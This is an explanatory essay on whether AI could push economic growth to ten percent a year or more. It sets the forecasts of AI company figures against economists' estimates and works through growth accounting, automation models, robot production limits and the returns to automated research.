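# Could AI raise economic growth to ten percent a year? Growth models, GDP measurement and inflation

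## What ten percent growth would mean

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly change in gross domestic product (GDP), the total of everything a country makes for final use in a year. In the United States and other rich countries, GDP has long grown by two to three percent a year, or about two percent per person. Several leaders and researchers at AI companies expect AI to raise GDP growth to ten percent a year or more, some of them within a few years. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect far less.

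*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), collects the best-known of these predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He made this prediction in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, and added that regulation, public resistance and a continued preference for human nannies might hold down the overall figures. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised his readers to allow for "economic doublings" in their expectations of the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

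On 24 December 2025, Musk predicted double-digit American growth within 12 to 18 months and called triple-digit growth possible in about five years, ForkLog reported. By September 2026 he expected about 4 percent for 2027, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The median projection at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was 2.4 percent.

Moll and Imas consider growth rates above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and call even that massive. They think the explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but doubt that it will raise GDP growth above 10 percent, because in their account that requires five separate assumptions to hold at once. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

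Most published estimates support their view. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen studies, twelve of which estimate that AI would add less than three percentage points a year to growth. The lowest estimate is 0.07 points. The other two studies, with estimates of 18 and 30 percent, use models in which machines eventually take over all or most work. However, several of the low estimates rest on assumptions about what AI could do in 2023 or 2024 that quickly became outdated.

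Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put largely the same questions to 10,980 American adults and to staff at Anthropic. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The researchers then fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4 percent from the public's answers and 17.1 percent from the staff's, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Differences in beliefs about how much time AI saves account for the largest part of the gap. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. The survey is consistent with that suspicion, but equally consistent with insiders having seen sooner what is coming to other workplaces.

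### Doublings and levels

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the growth rate becomes a large difference in the size of the economy over time. After *t* years at a growth rate *g*, an economy is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size. For modest rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
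|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Moll and Imas recommend starting from the size columns, first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. They bet that most people would arrive at much lower rates this way. Even the bold-sounding forecast that America will be twice as rich by 2041 requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 10 percent, the American economy would grow from about $31 trillion now to about $129 trillion in 15 years at today's prices, roughly what the whole world produces now.

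The later growth starts, the faster it must be to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years, doubling the economy by the end requires 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent.

The same growth can sound very different as an annual rate and as a change in the size of the economy. In the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios, American GDP rises from $30.98 trillion in 2026 to $44.44 trillion in 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, admitted that an expansion on this scale sounds "very outlandish", according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). Yet it averages 9.4 percent a year, slightly less than the bottom of Amodei's range, and lasts only four years.

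The same arithmetic applies to Douglas's phrase "economic doublings". Moll and Imas take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but a doubling could take longer than a year. Two doublings over the 2030s would require growth of about 15 percent a year, and three would require 23 percent. In another statement, which the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻 reported in *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, Douglas said that by the early 2030s AI might add productive capacity equal to a second world GDP, provided that spending on computing keeps growing fast. One doubling in six years is growth of 12 percent a year, which is far below 100 percent but still far outside the range most economists accept.

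### What GDP counts and where growth comes from

All these rates refer to real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices. Nominal GDP is the value of a year's final output at that year's prices, so it rises when a country produces more and also when prices go up. If an economy bakes 100 loaves at $1.00 each one year and 102 loaves at $1.03 each the next, its nominal GDP rises from $100 to about $105, or 5 percent. Inflation, the general rise in prices, accounts for 3 percentage points of that, and real GDP grows by 2 percent.

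An actual economy produces millions of different things, and nobody can add loaves to haircuts. Statisticians average the growth of all the quantities and use each good's share of total spending as its weight. If computing services take 5 percent of spending and their quantity doubles within a year, they add about 5 points to real growth. If they take half a percent, the same doubling adds half a point. (Agencies keep updating these shares, a method called chain-weighting, and with falling prices this matters a great deal.)

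Economists trace output back to two broad inputs. Labour is the hours people work. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other equipment, which grows through investment. The income from production goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital, and these portions are the factor shares: very roughly 60 percent for labour and 40 percent for capital in the United States. Output can also grow faster than the inputs do, because of better technology or better organisation. Total factor productivity, or TFP, measures output per combined unit of labour and capital, and growth accounting puts the pieces together:

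growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

Capital and labour growth are weighted by each input's share of income because, in competitive markets, that share indicates how strongly output responds to the input. With round numbers close to those of a rich country, TFP grows by 0.7 percent, capital by 2.5 percent and labour by 0.5 percent. If the weights are 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, output grows by 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.3, or 2 percent.

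To reach 10 percent with the same workforce, TFP growth would have to rise from 0.7 to 8.7 percent a year. If the extra growth came from capital instead, the capital stock would have to grow by 22.5 percent a year, because only 40 percent of its growth passes through to output. No rich country at peace has done either. But if machines could do what workers do, capital's share would climb towards 100 percent, and growth in the number of machines would pass through to output almost in full. Much of the theoretical case for very fast growth comes from that change in capital's share.

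A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve, sets a short-term interest rate, called the policy rate, that guides what banks charge each other and, through them, what households and companies pay to borrow. When spending exceeds what the economy can produce, prices rise faster, and the central bank raises the rate to discourage borrowing and reduce demand. When spending is too weak, it lowers the rate. Most central banks in rich countries aim for inflation of about 2 percent and have no target for growth, but a boom that raised spending before it raised production would soon lead them to raise interest rates.

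### How fast economies have grown

GDP per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report finds no sign that growth is speeding up and some recent signs that it is slowing. Electricity, the car, antibiotics and the computer all arrived during that time without moving the long-run rate far from 2 percent. This is the simplest historical reason to doubt that one more technology will raise it to 10 percent.

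Growth looks less steady over a longer period. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates combined by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took a thousand years. One that ended in 1860 took a century, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took about 15 years. Since then, doublings have taken 20 years or more. Aschenbrenner relies on a similar table by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the doubling time falls from 860 years in the farming era to 58 in the age of commerce and 15 in the industrial age. If the doubling time fell about fourfold again, as it did in the last of those steps, growth would reach nearly 20 percent a year.

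The growth rate has jumped before in the past ten thousand years, which is evidence against treating 2 percent as a law of nature. But the table is weak evidence for when another jump might happen, because it contains only three transitions and the output figures for the early ones are largely reconstructed. The fastest doubling of output for the world as a whole took 15 years, which is growth of 4.7 percent a year. The baseline that Moll and Imas propose for an AI boom would already match that rate in a single mature economy.

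Individual countries have grown much faster. Japan grew by 9 to 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China by close to 10 percent for three decades after 1978. In a passage about its growth model GATE that Cunningham quotes, the research group Epoch AI likens world growth of 12 percent to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

These countries were catching up. A poor country can buy machines and copy methods developed elsewhere, and move farmhands into factories where they produce several times as much. Capital is scarce at the start, so each new power station or railway adds a lot. These opportunities shrink as the country catches up with the leaders, and growth slows. Japan's fell to around 4 percent in the 1970s and 1980s. An economy at the technological frontier has to invent new technology rather than copy it, and it already has plenty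 of machines for each worker.

The East Asian record shows that a large society can build, train and reorganise fast enough to grow 10 percent a year for a generation without collapsing. It doesn't show where a country at the technological frontier would find the backlog of unused technology that made this growth possible. People who expect fast growth reply, in effect, that AI would create the backlog by inventing technology faster than firms can install it, and would also supply the workers.

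Frontier economies have achieved double-digit growth only in short bursts. American real GDP grew by 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, as war production drew in workers and plants that the Depression had left idle, and it fell by more than a tenth in 1946. In the third quarter of 2020 it grew at an annualised rate of about 35 percent, because businesses were reopening after the spring's pandemic shutdowns. In both episodes, growth came from putting existing capacity back to work, so it could not have continued for a decade.

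### Which growth, where and by when

People who argue about "ten percent growth" often mean different things by it. A single year of growth above ten percent is a much weaker claim than ten such years in a row, and it is weaker still if the economy is recovering from a slump. For this reason, a public bet on growth described in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* measures the rise from the previous peak.

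The wager also uses output per person rather than total output. The US population grows slowly, so today this changes the growth rate by only about half a percentage point a year or less, but over a century the difference is large.

Growth of 10 percent would mean less in one small economy than in the world as a whole. Small economies sometimes grow very fast for reasons that have little to do with new technology. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there on paper, and Guyana's rose by more than 60 percent in 2022 because of offshore oil. A country that hosted a large part of the world's data centres might see a similar jump while world growth stayed near its usual 3 percent. For the whole world to grow by 10 percent, the boom would have to reach farms and building sites in countries that are slow to adopt new technology.

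The forecasts also cover different periods. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and don't argue about 2080 or 2100. Open Philanthropy defines "explosive" growth as more than 30 percent a year for the world, and its report concludes that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility of such growth at some point this century. These two views are compatible. Moll and Imas do disagree with people like Amodei about whether real GDP in rich countries will grow by 10 percent or more a year for several consecutive years, starting before about 2040.

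Three kinds of argument bear on that claim. Growth theorists ask whether machines that replace workers or do research could raise output so fast, and whether slow tasks, scarce materials or slow adoption would limit that growth. Measurement specialists ask whether real GDP would reflect such a change at all, because goods count for less in the statistics as they become cheap, and many new ones are barely counted. Some macroeconomists argue that inflation, interest rates or total spending would stop a boom, and others argue that financial market prices are already evidence against one.

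## Growth from machines that can do workers' jobs

The standard model of growth through investment goes back to the American economist Robert Solow, who published it in 1956. In the model, output depends on capital, labour and technology. People save a fixed part of their income every year, and their savings pay for new machines and buildings. A common version is

*Y* = *T* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *Y* is output, *K* is the capital stock, *L* is the number of workers and *T* is total factor productivity. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour.

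If the capital stock doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises by 32 percent, a factor of 2^0.4. A workshop with ten carpenters gains a lot from its first ten power saws and very little from the next ten, because nobody is free to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns. But twice as many machines still need twice as many replacements as they wear out.

Suppose, for illustration, that the capital stock is worth three years of output, people save 25 percent of their income, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8.3 percent to the stock and wear removes 5 percent, so capital grows by 3.3 percent and output by 0.4 times that, or 1.3 percent. Growth slows as capital piles up, and it stops when the stock is worth five years of output, because replacing worn-out machines then uses up all the saving. By then output is only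 about 40 percent higher than at the start, and further growth requires more workers or better technology.

### How easily machines replace workers

Growth fades in this example because machines need people to run them. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how strong that need is. If it equals two, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2 percent more capital per worker. In Solow's formula as written above, the elasticity is exactly one. A more general formula lets it vary:

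*Y* = [*a* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

The number *a* is a weight on capital, and capital's share of income is *a* × *K*^*ρ* divided by everything inside the square brackets.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review this formula's implications in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. If the elasticity is below one, capital and labour are complements. Output approaches a ceiling that depends on the size of the workforce, however many machines there are, and capital's share of income falls towards zero. If the elasticity is above one, output has no such ceiling, and capital's share rises towards 100 percent as machines accumulate. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, adding machines raises output in the same way as adding workers.

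According to the estimates they cite, the elasticity today is one or lower. AI would have to raise it, and getting it above one would not be enough by itself. In the illustrative economy with an elasticity of two, output per unit of capital never falls below 0.053 a year. But at that level, saving a quarter of output adds only 1.3 percent to the capital stock each year, less than the 5 percent that wears out, so growth still stops.

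Today's low elasticity is weaker evidence against fast growth than it looks, because it describes an economy in which machines can do a roughly fixed set of tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy where that set expands as data accumulate. Capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation, but as machines take over more tasks, capital comes to dominate production. Growth can then keep accelerating even though the elasticity is low at each step.

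### The fully automated economy

Under full automation, machines do every task, including making more machines. The workforce no longer limits production, and the production function shrinks to

*Y* = *A* × *K*

where *A* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If *s* is the saving rate and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year, the capital stock changes by *sY* − *dK*, which equals *sAK* − *dK*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

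growth = *sA* − *d*

Every new machine in effect comes with its own operator, so the growth rate does not depend on the size of the capital stock. A rich economy therefore grows as fast as a poor one with the same saving rate and technology. Economists call this an AK model.

With the same illustrative numbers (*A* at 1/3, *s* at 25 percent, *d* at 5 percent), growth is 3.3 percent. Unlike the 1.3 percent growth in the economy with a fixed workforce, this growth never fades. But it is still well below ten percent, even though machines do all the work. To reach ten percent, the economy would have to save 45 percent of its income or raise output per unit of capital to 0.6.

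| Output per unit of capital | Growth if saving is 25% | Growth if saving is 45% | Growth if saving is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 10% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 95% |

China has saved roughly 45 percent of its income in recent decades, so that figure is high but plausible. Automation could itself raise the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek note that automation shifts income from wages to capital, and that people who live mainly on capital save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly on wages. But higher returns on capital could lower the saving rate if owners feel rich enough to spend more.

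Automation might even reduce the savings that fund it for a while, because workers who lose their wages stop saving. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when an economy reaches "breakaway", the point at which workers' savings are no longer needed because the owners of machines save enough from their own income to pay for all further automation. In their model, automating another task can bring breakaway closer even if it slightly lowers total output, because it moves income to these owners, whose savings pay for machines.

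Output per unit of capital depends largely on what a machine worker costs. A worker who uses $450,000 of equipment and buildings to produce $150,000 a year gives the ratio of 1/3 from the example. Replacing the worker with a $30,000 robot lowers the ratio to 0.31. A $300,000 robot lowers it to 0.2, and at a saving rate of 25 percent the economy stops growing. But robots can also work at night. If the same equipment ran for twice as many hours a week, *A* would roughly double, which is about enough for ten percent growth at an ordinary saving rate.

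### How fast machines could copy themselves

A single number for all capital doesn't distinguish houses from machine tools, though only the machine tools help to make more capital. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) therefore starts from official tables of what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses these tables to calculate how much steel, machinery and construction work it takes to build another steelworks, another machine shop and so on. He then looks for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if nobody consumed anything, a method he takes from the mathematician John von Neumann.

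His series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the economy could double in 1.1 years with free labour, the production methods of 2017 and plants running their current hours. Paying for computing and for robots at $30,000 each lengthens this to 1.2 years, or to 2.1 if both are ten times as expensive. In a fuller version, plants run day and night as in a wartime mobilisation, but mining costs more and factories take time to build. The doubling time is then 1.2 years, or about 2.2 years if people consume a plausible part of the output.

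These rates are far higher than any in the table's 25 percent column, partly because Binder's economy reinvests much more and partly because it makes very different things. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output today and would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix, while construction would rise from 5 to almost 20 percent. An economy that doubles every year in this way produces hardly anything that people want for its own sake.

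Getting there would also take time, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal to switch at once. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, so a one-year doubling in his model doesn't mean that GDP would grow by 100 percent.

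Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced computer chips would slow the whole process, because chip factories are extremely complex and their equipment has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but conceded that a similar problem could exist within one of his broader industry categories. This is a weakness of the method, because the tables record what industries spend, and spending more may not get a machine delivered sooner if only a handful of firms can make it.

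### Machines that keep improving

The model so far assumes fixed technology. If machines also improve, output per unit of capital (*A*) rises and growth speeds up. Suppose *A* rises by 2 percent a year in the illustrative economy with 25 percent saving. Output growth then starts at 5.3 percent, passes 10 percent after about 22 years and 20 percent after about 51. The steady 2 percent improvement alone causes this acceleration, because each generation of machines builds the next one faster.

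History gives some reason to expect machines to improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, task by task, the productivity of machines in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automating a task therefore brings a lasting gain in growth as well as an immediate saving.

Growth in this model can rise only as far as the saving rate times the fastest rate at which machines could ever reproduce. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, uses biology to gauge how high that rate might be. An octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. He considers this a lower bound for robots, because evolution didn't optimise octopuses for speed of reproduction and robots could share the work along a specialised supply chain. On this reasoning, growth could peak at a million or more times today's rate.

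The octopus is a weak guide to industry, though, because its eggs are tiny, the sea supplies the food, and almost all of the young die before they grow up. The comparison shows that nature allows very fast copying where materials and energy are at hand, but not that an industrial economy could supply them. Trammell cites Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who argue that superintelligent robots trying to copy themselves would probably be multiplying about that fast before natural resources ran short. Binder estimates that an automated economy using roughly today's methods would double about once a year, and he lists Davidson and Hadshar among those with similar estimates.

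Trammell's own forecast is much more cautious than the octopus suggests. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently limits GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. His median estimate for peak growth is about ten times today's rate, or between 20 and 30 percent a year. He adds that growth could be slower than today's even under full automation, partly because of how real GDP treats new goods.

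### The review by Erdil and Besiroglu

The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that growth might jump from 4.3 percent to around 40 percent a year once machines could do most jobs. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy gave a tentative 30 percent probability of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which Open Philanthropy also funded, was the first to rate so many separate objections by how likely each was to prevent growth of 30 percent a year.

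They give three arguments in favour. The one they find strongest is that automated research could make growth accelerate even if the returns to capital diminish. Another is that output could jump suddenly. If machines took over 90 percent of tasks and could perform them almost without limit, output might rise 100-fold as all remaining effort moved to the last tenth. Even a one-off gain of this size would mean explosive growth for a while if it happened within a decade or so.

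The remaining argument extends the Solow model to let firms buy digital workers. The authors estimate that one digital worker costs roughly $15,000 in hardware and electricity if an AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. In the model, growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if people save 20 percent of their income.

That is nine times the 3.3 percent in the illustrative economy, at a lower saving rate. The difference arises because the digital workers are cheap and use little equipment. By the review's figures, the United States has about $420,000 of capital per worker. In the model, growth is fastest when each digital worker gets only about $6,400. A programmer might manage with that, but a bricklayer or a steelworker could not. The authors point out that the estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, explosive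 growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. Binder's method avoids the problem of missing equipment because each industry in his model keeps the machines it uses.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections. They think it "unlikely" that regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or faulty statistics would block explosive growth. They think it "very unlikely" that research getting harder, a preference for human-made goods or physical limits would do so. They give the same rating to the objection that AI won't speed up growth because earlier inventions such as electricity didn't. They argue that labour is the only major input that an economy can't increase by reinvesting its output, and that electricity and computers didn't change this but an AI that can replace workers would.

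They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, provided that AI can automate nearly all work. They regard any estimate below 20 percent as unreasonably low. Elsewhere in the paper, they give even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening this century, which is a bolder claim because it doesn't assume the automation. Epoch AI's summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, gives the odds as "perhaps slightly better than even". The number is best read as a rough personal judgement. It also covers the period up to 2100 and a threshold of 30 percent, so it gives little guidance on whether growth will reach ten percent before 2040.

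### What critics and supporters have added since

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objected within two months that AK growth requires the exponent on capital to be exactly one. If the exponent is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually make growth fade, as in Solow's model.

This is correct, but growth can fade very slowly. If capital starts out growing by 10 percent a year at the illustrative rates of saving and wear, an exponent of 0.95 instead of one still leaves it growing by 9 percent after 15 years. With an exponent of 0.8, it is growing by just under 7 percent by then. Whether the exponent is exactly one matters a great deal for growth over centuries and much less for a boom of a decade or two.

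Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work, while land and other natural resources are fixed and earn 5 percent of income. Long-run growth then equals TFP growth divided by 0.05. With TFP growth of 0.7 percent, about what rich countries have now, this comes to 14 percent a year. But by a calculation similar to the previous one, growth would take roughly 160 years to climb from 4 percent to 10 at the illustrative saving rate, so the long-run rate is almost no guide to the next 15 years.

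The basic theory is now hardly in dispute. Even Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is coming soon, show that a modified version of the Solow model they teach undergraduates can produce explosive growth from modest-looking numbers. Binder concludes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. He is only partly right, because two of the five assumptions that Moll and Imas doubt are economic: that people will keep spending heavily on what machines make, and that firms will find buyers and so keep investing. They also doubt that automation will spread quickly through the whole economy, which depends mostly on the state of the technology.

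### Whether AI can do the physical work

In these models, growth comes from machines that build machines. That requires physical work by people or machines, such as digging ore, pouring concrete and assembling robots. Today's AI does a different kind of work, such as writing software and proving theorems.

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job would soon do physical jobs too. Remote work already includes animation and mechanical engineering, which demand a good grasp of space and movement. He also points out that robot bodies have long been good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build on the seabed and perform surgery. The machines lacked a competent controller that cost less than a person on site.

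The history of remote control only partly supports Binder's argument. As he says, remote control was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't be present, so its history provides little evidence about whether such machines could match the speed and cost of an ordinary builder. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much simpler than running a steelworks. He adds that current AI is not close to doing everything people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

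If robots did become capable enough, their price probably wouldn't stop firms from using them. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a capital share of 40 percent, firms start building robots once the capital per worker is worth more than two-thirds of a robot's cost. At $420,000 of capital per worker, a robot that could do a worker's entire job would pay for itself at any price below about $640,000. Binder expects mass-produced humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars.

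The number of robots is a more serious constraint. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that control a robot's joints, currently limits production to around 500,000 a year. At that rate, it would take 330 years to build one for each of America's 165 million workers, or a little over 80 years if each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people. However, humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. If the doubling continued, factories would be making 165 million robots a year in less than seven years, though few industries have kept up such a pace from a small base to a very large one.

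Robots would not have to replace every worker for growth to reach ten percent a year. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines make machines without human help while consumer goods still need workers. If capital's share in making consumer goods is 40 percent, consumption grows at 40 percent of the rate at which capital grows. Consumption growth of ten percent a year would then require capital to grow by 25 percent a year, but robots would not have to do jobs such as cutting hair or looking after children. The jobs that matter most for this kind of growth are in mines, factories and power plants, and on building sites.

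The data showed little sign of such a shift when Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025. Capital and labour were still complements, growth was not rising, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed no build-up towards explosive growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on explosive growth, the sceptic says that economists don't usually attribute East Asia's rapid growth to a sudden influx of intelligence. If AI can do office work but robots lag behind, people will still have to build the power plants and data centres, and the number of available workers will limit how fast the stock of machines can grow. Such an AI could still do research, which is mostly cognitive work, and raise growth by inventing better technology.

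## Growth from automating research

Anyone can use the results of research. A new robot works in one factory, but a better robot design improves every factory that adopts it. Growth theorists therefore treat technology as a stock of ideas to which research adds. In a model that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995, leaving out a constant that sets the units,

yearly change in *A* = *A*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*

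Here *A* is the stock of ideas (no longer output per unit of capital, as in the AK model), and *R* is the amount of research. Economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is below one if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent *φ* (phi) is positive if past discoveries mostly help researchers make new ones, and negative if they mostly leave only harder discoveries to make.

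Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth of *A* = *R*^*λ* / *A*^(1 − *φ*)

If *φ* is below one, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, because the denominator keeps rising. Growth stays constant only if the numerator rises equally fast, which means that *λ* times the growth of *R* must equal (1 − *φ*) times the growth of *A*. So

steady growth of *A* = [*λ* / (1 − *φ*)] × growth of *R*

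The ratio in brackets is the return to research. It tells how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research.

### Why constant growth has needed ever more research

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured American research effort as spending on research, software and other creative work, divided by the pay of highly educated workers. By this measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. To keep growth constant, the country had to double its research effort about every 13 years.

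Research productivity also fell within narrow fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research on crops, cancer and heart disease also yielded less and less per researcher.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues set *λ* at one and estimate 1 − *φ* at 3.4, which makes the return to research 0.29. For TFP to grow by 10 percent a year, research would have to grow by 34 percent a year, or 80-fold in 15 years. If 1 percent of workers did research at the start, 80 percent would have to do it by the end.

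GDP growth of 10 percent requires somewhat less, because in the long run capital grows along with output and adds to growth. With the factor shares used earlier and a workforce growing by 0.5 percent a year, TFP growth of about 5.7 percent would be enough. Research would still have to grow by 19 percent a year, or about 14-fold in 15 years.

An AI that multiplied the number of researchers only once would raise growth only temporarily. If the amount of research rose eightfold overnight and then went back to growing by 4.3 percent a year, TFP growth would jump from 1.3 to 10 percent a year, then fall to 5 percent within four years. Productivity would end up about 84 percent higher than on its old path.

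Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues compare research with productivity growth in the same period, although research raises productivity over many years and old knowledge loses value. A constant delay would hardly change the long-run ratio, because research grew fairly steadily. It would matter much more in a sudden boom, when most of the gains might arrive years after the research. Bloom and colleagues mention that the decline may also have occurred because companies now do more research merely to defend their market position. To the extent that this is true, 0.29 understates what research could achieve.

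### When machines do the research

The number of human researchers depends on population and education. The number of AI researchers depends on how many computers there are and how efficiently the software runs on them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to Jones's model. Let *C* be the amount of computing hardware, or compute, and let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given computer can do with it. If AI does all the research, then *R* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

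yearly change in *A* = *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ*)

Dividing by *A* again gives

growth of *A* = *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1)

If *λ* + *φ* is greater than one, growth keeps speeding up as *A* rises, even if the number of computers stays fixed. This condition is equivalent to a return to research above one, which means that doubling the research more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and so supplies more than enough researchers for the next doubling.

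Small differences in the return near the threshold greatly change how fast efficiency improves. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and *λ* is one. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 25 years. With a return of exactly one, the same improvement takes ten years. With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and the thousandfold improvement takes just over six years. In the model, *A* then becomes infinite a little more than nine years after the start.

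Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity, since some limit would stop it first. He also shows that the result depends on the exact formula. If the yearly change in *A* were *A* × log *A*, *A* would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity. Reaching infinity would also require the time an AI takes to produce its successor to shrink towards zero, which is hard to imagine while training a model takes months.

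### Feedback through the rest of the economy

With a return of 0.29, the economy as a whole falls far short of the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two effects to Jones's model. Better technology in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth in the expanded model becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

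A made-up example shows why the loops have to be added up. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up further software improvements by 0.6 percent and chip improvements by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up further chip improvements by 0.6 percent and software improvements by 0.5 percent. Neither field would reach the threshold of one on its own. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a related condition, that a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

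In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in the other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The six years start when software research is already fully automated, not today. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this result as long as automation advances fast enough.

### What the return is for AI software

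Research on AI software seems to yield much higher returns than research in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with several earlier ones. The table's figures for the US economy and computer chips follow from the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, and the others are from Tadepalli's comparison.

| Field | Return to research | Range |
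|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.29 | not given |
| Computer chips | 5 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Estimates for chips are far above the threshold of one, but using a better chip design can require a new factory, which takes years to build. Better software can be used almost immediately. Most software estimates are slightly above one, with ranges that extend well below it.

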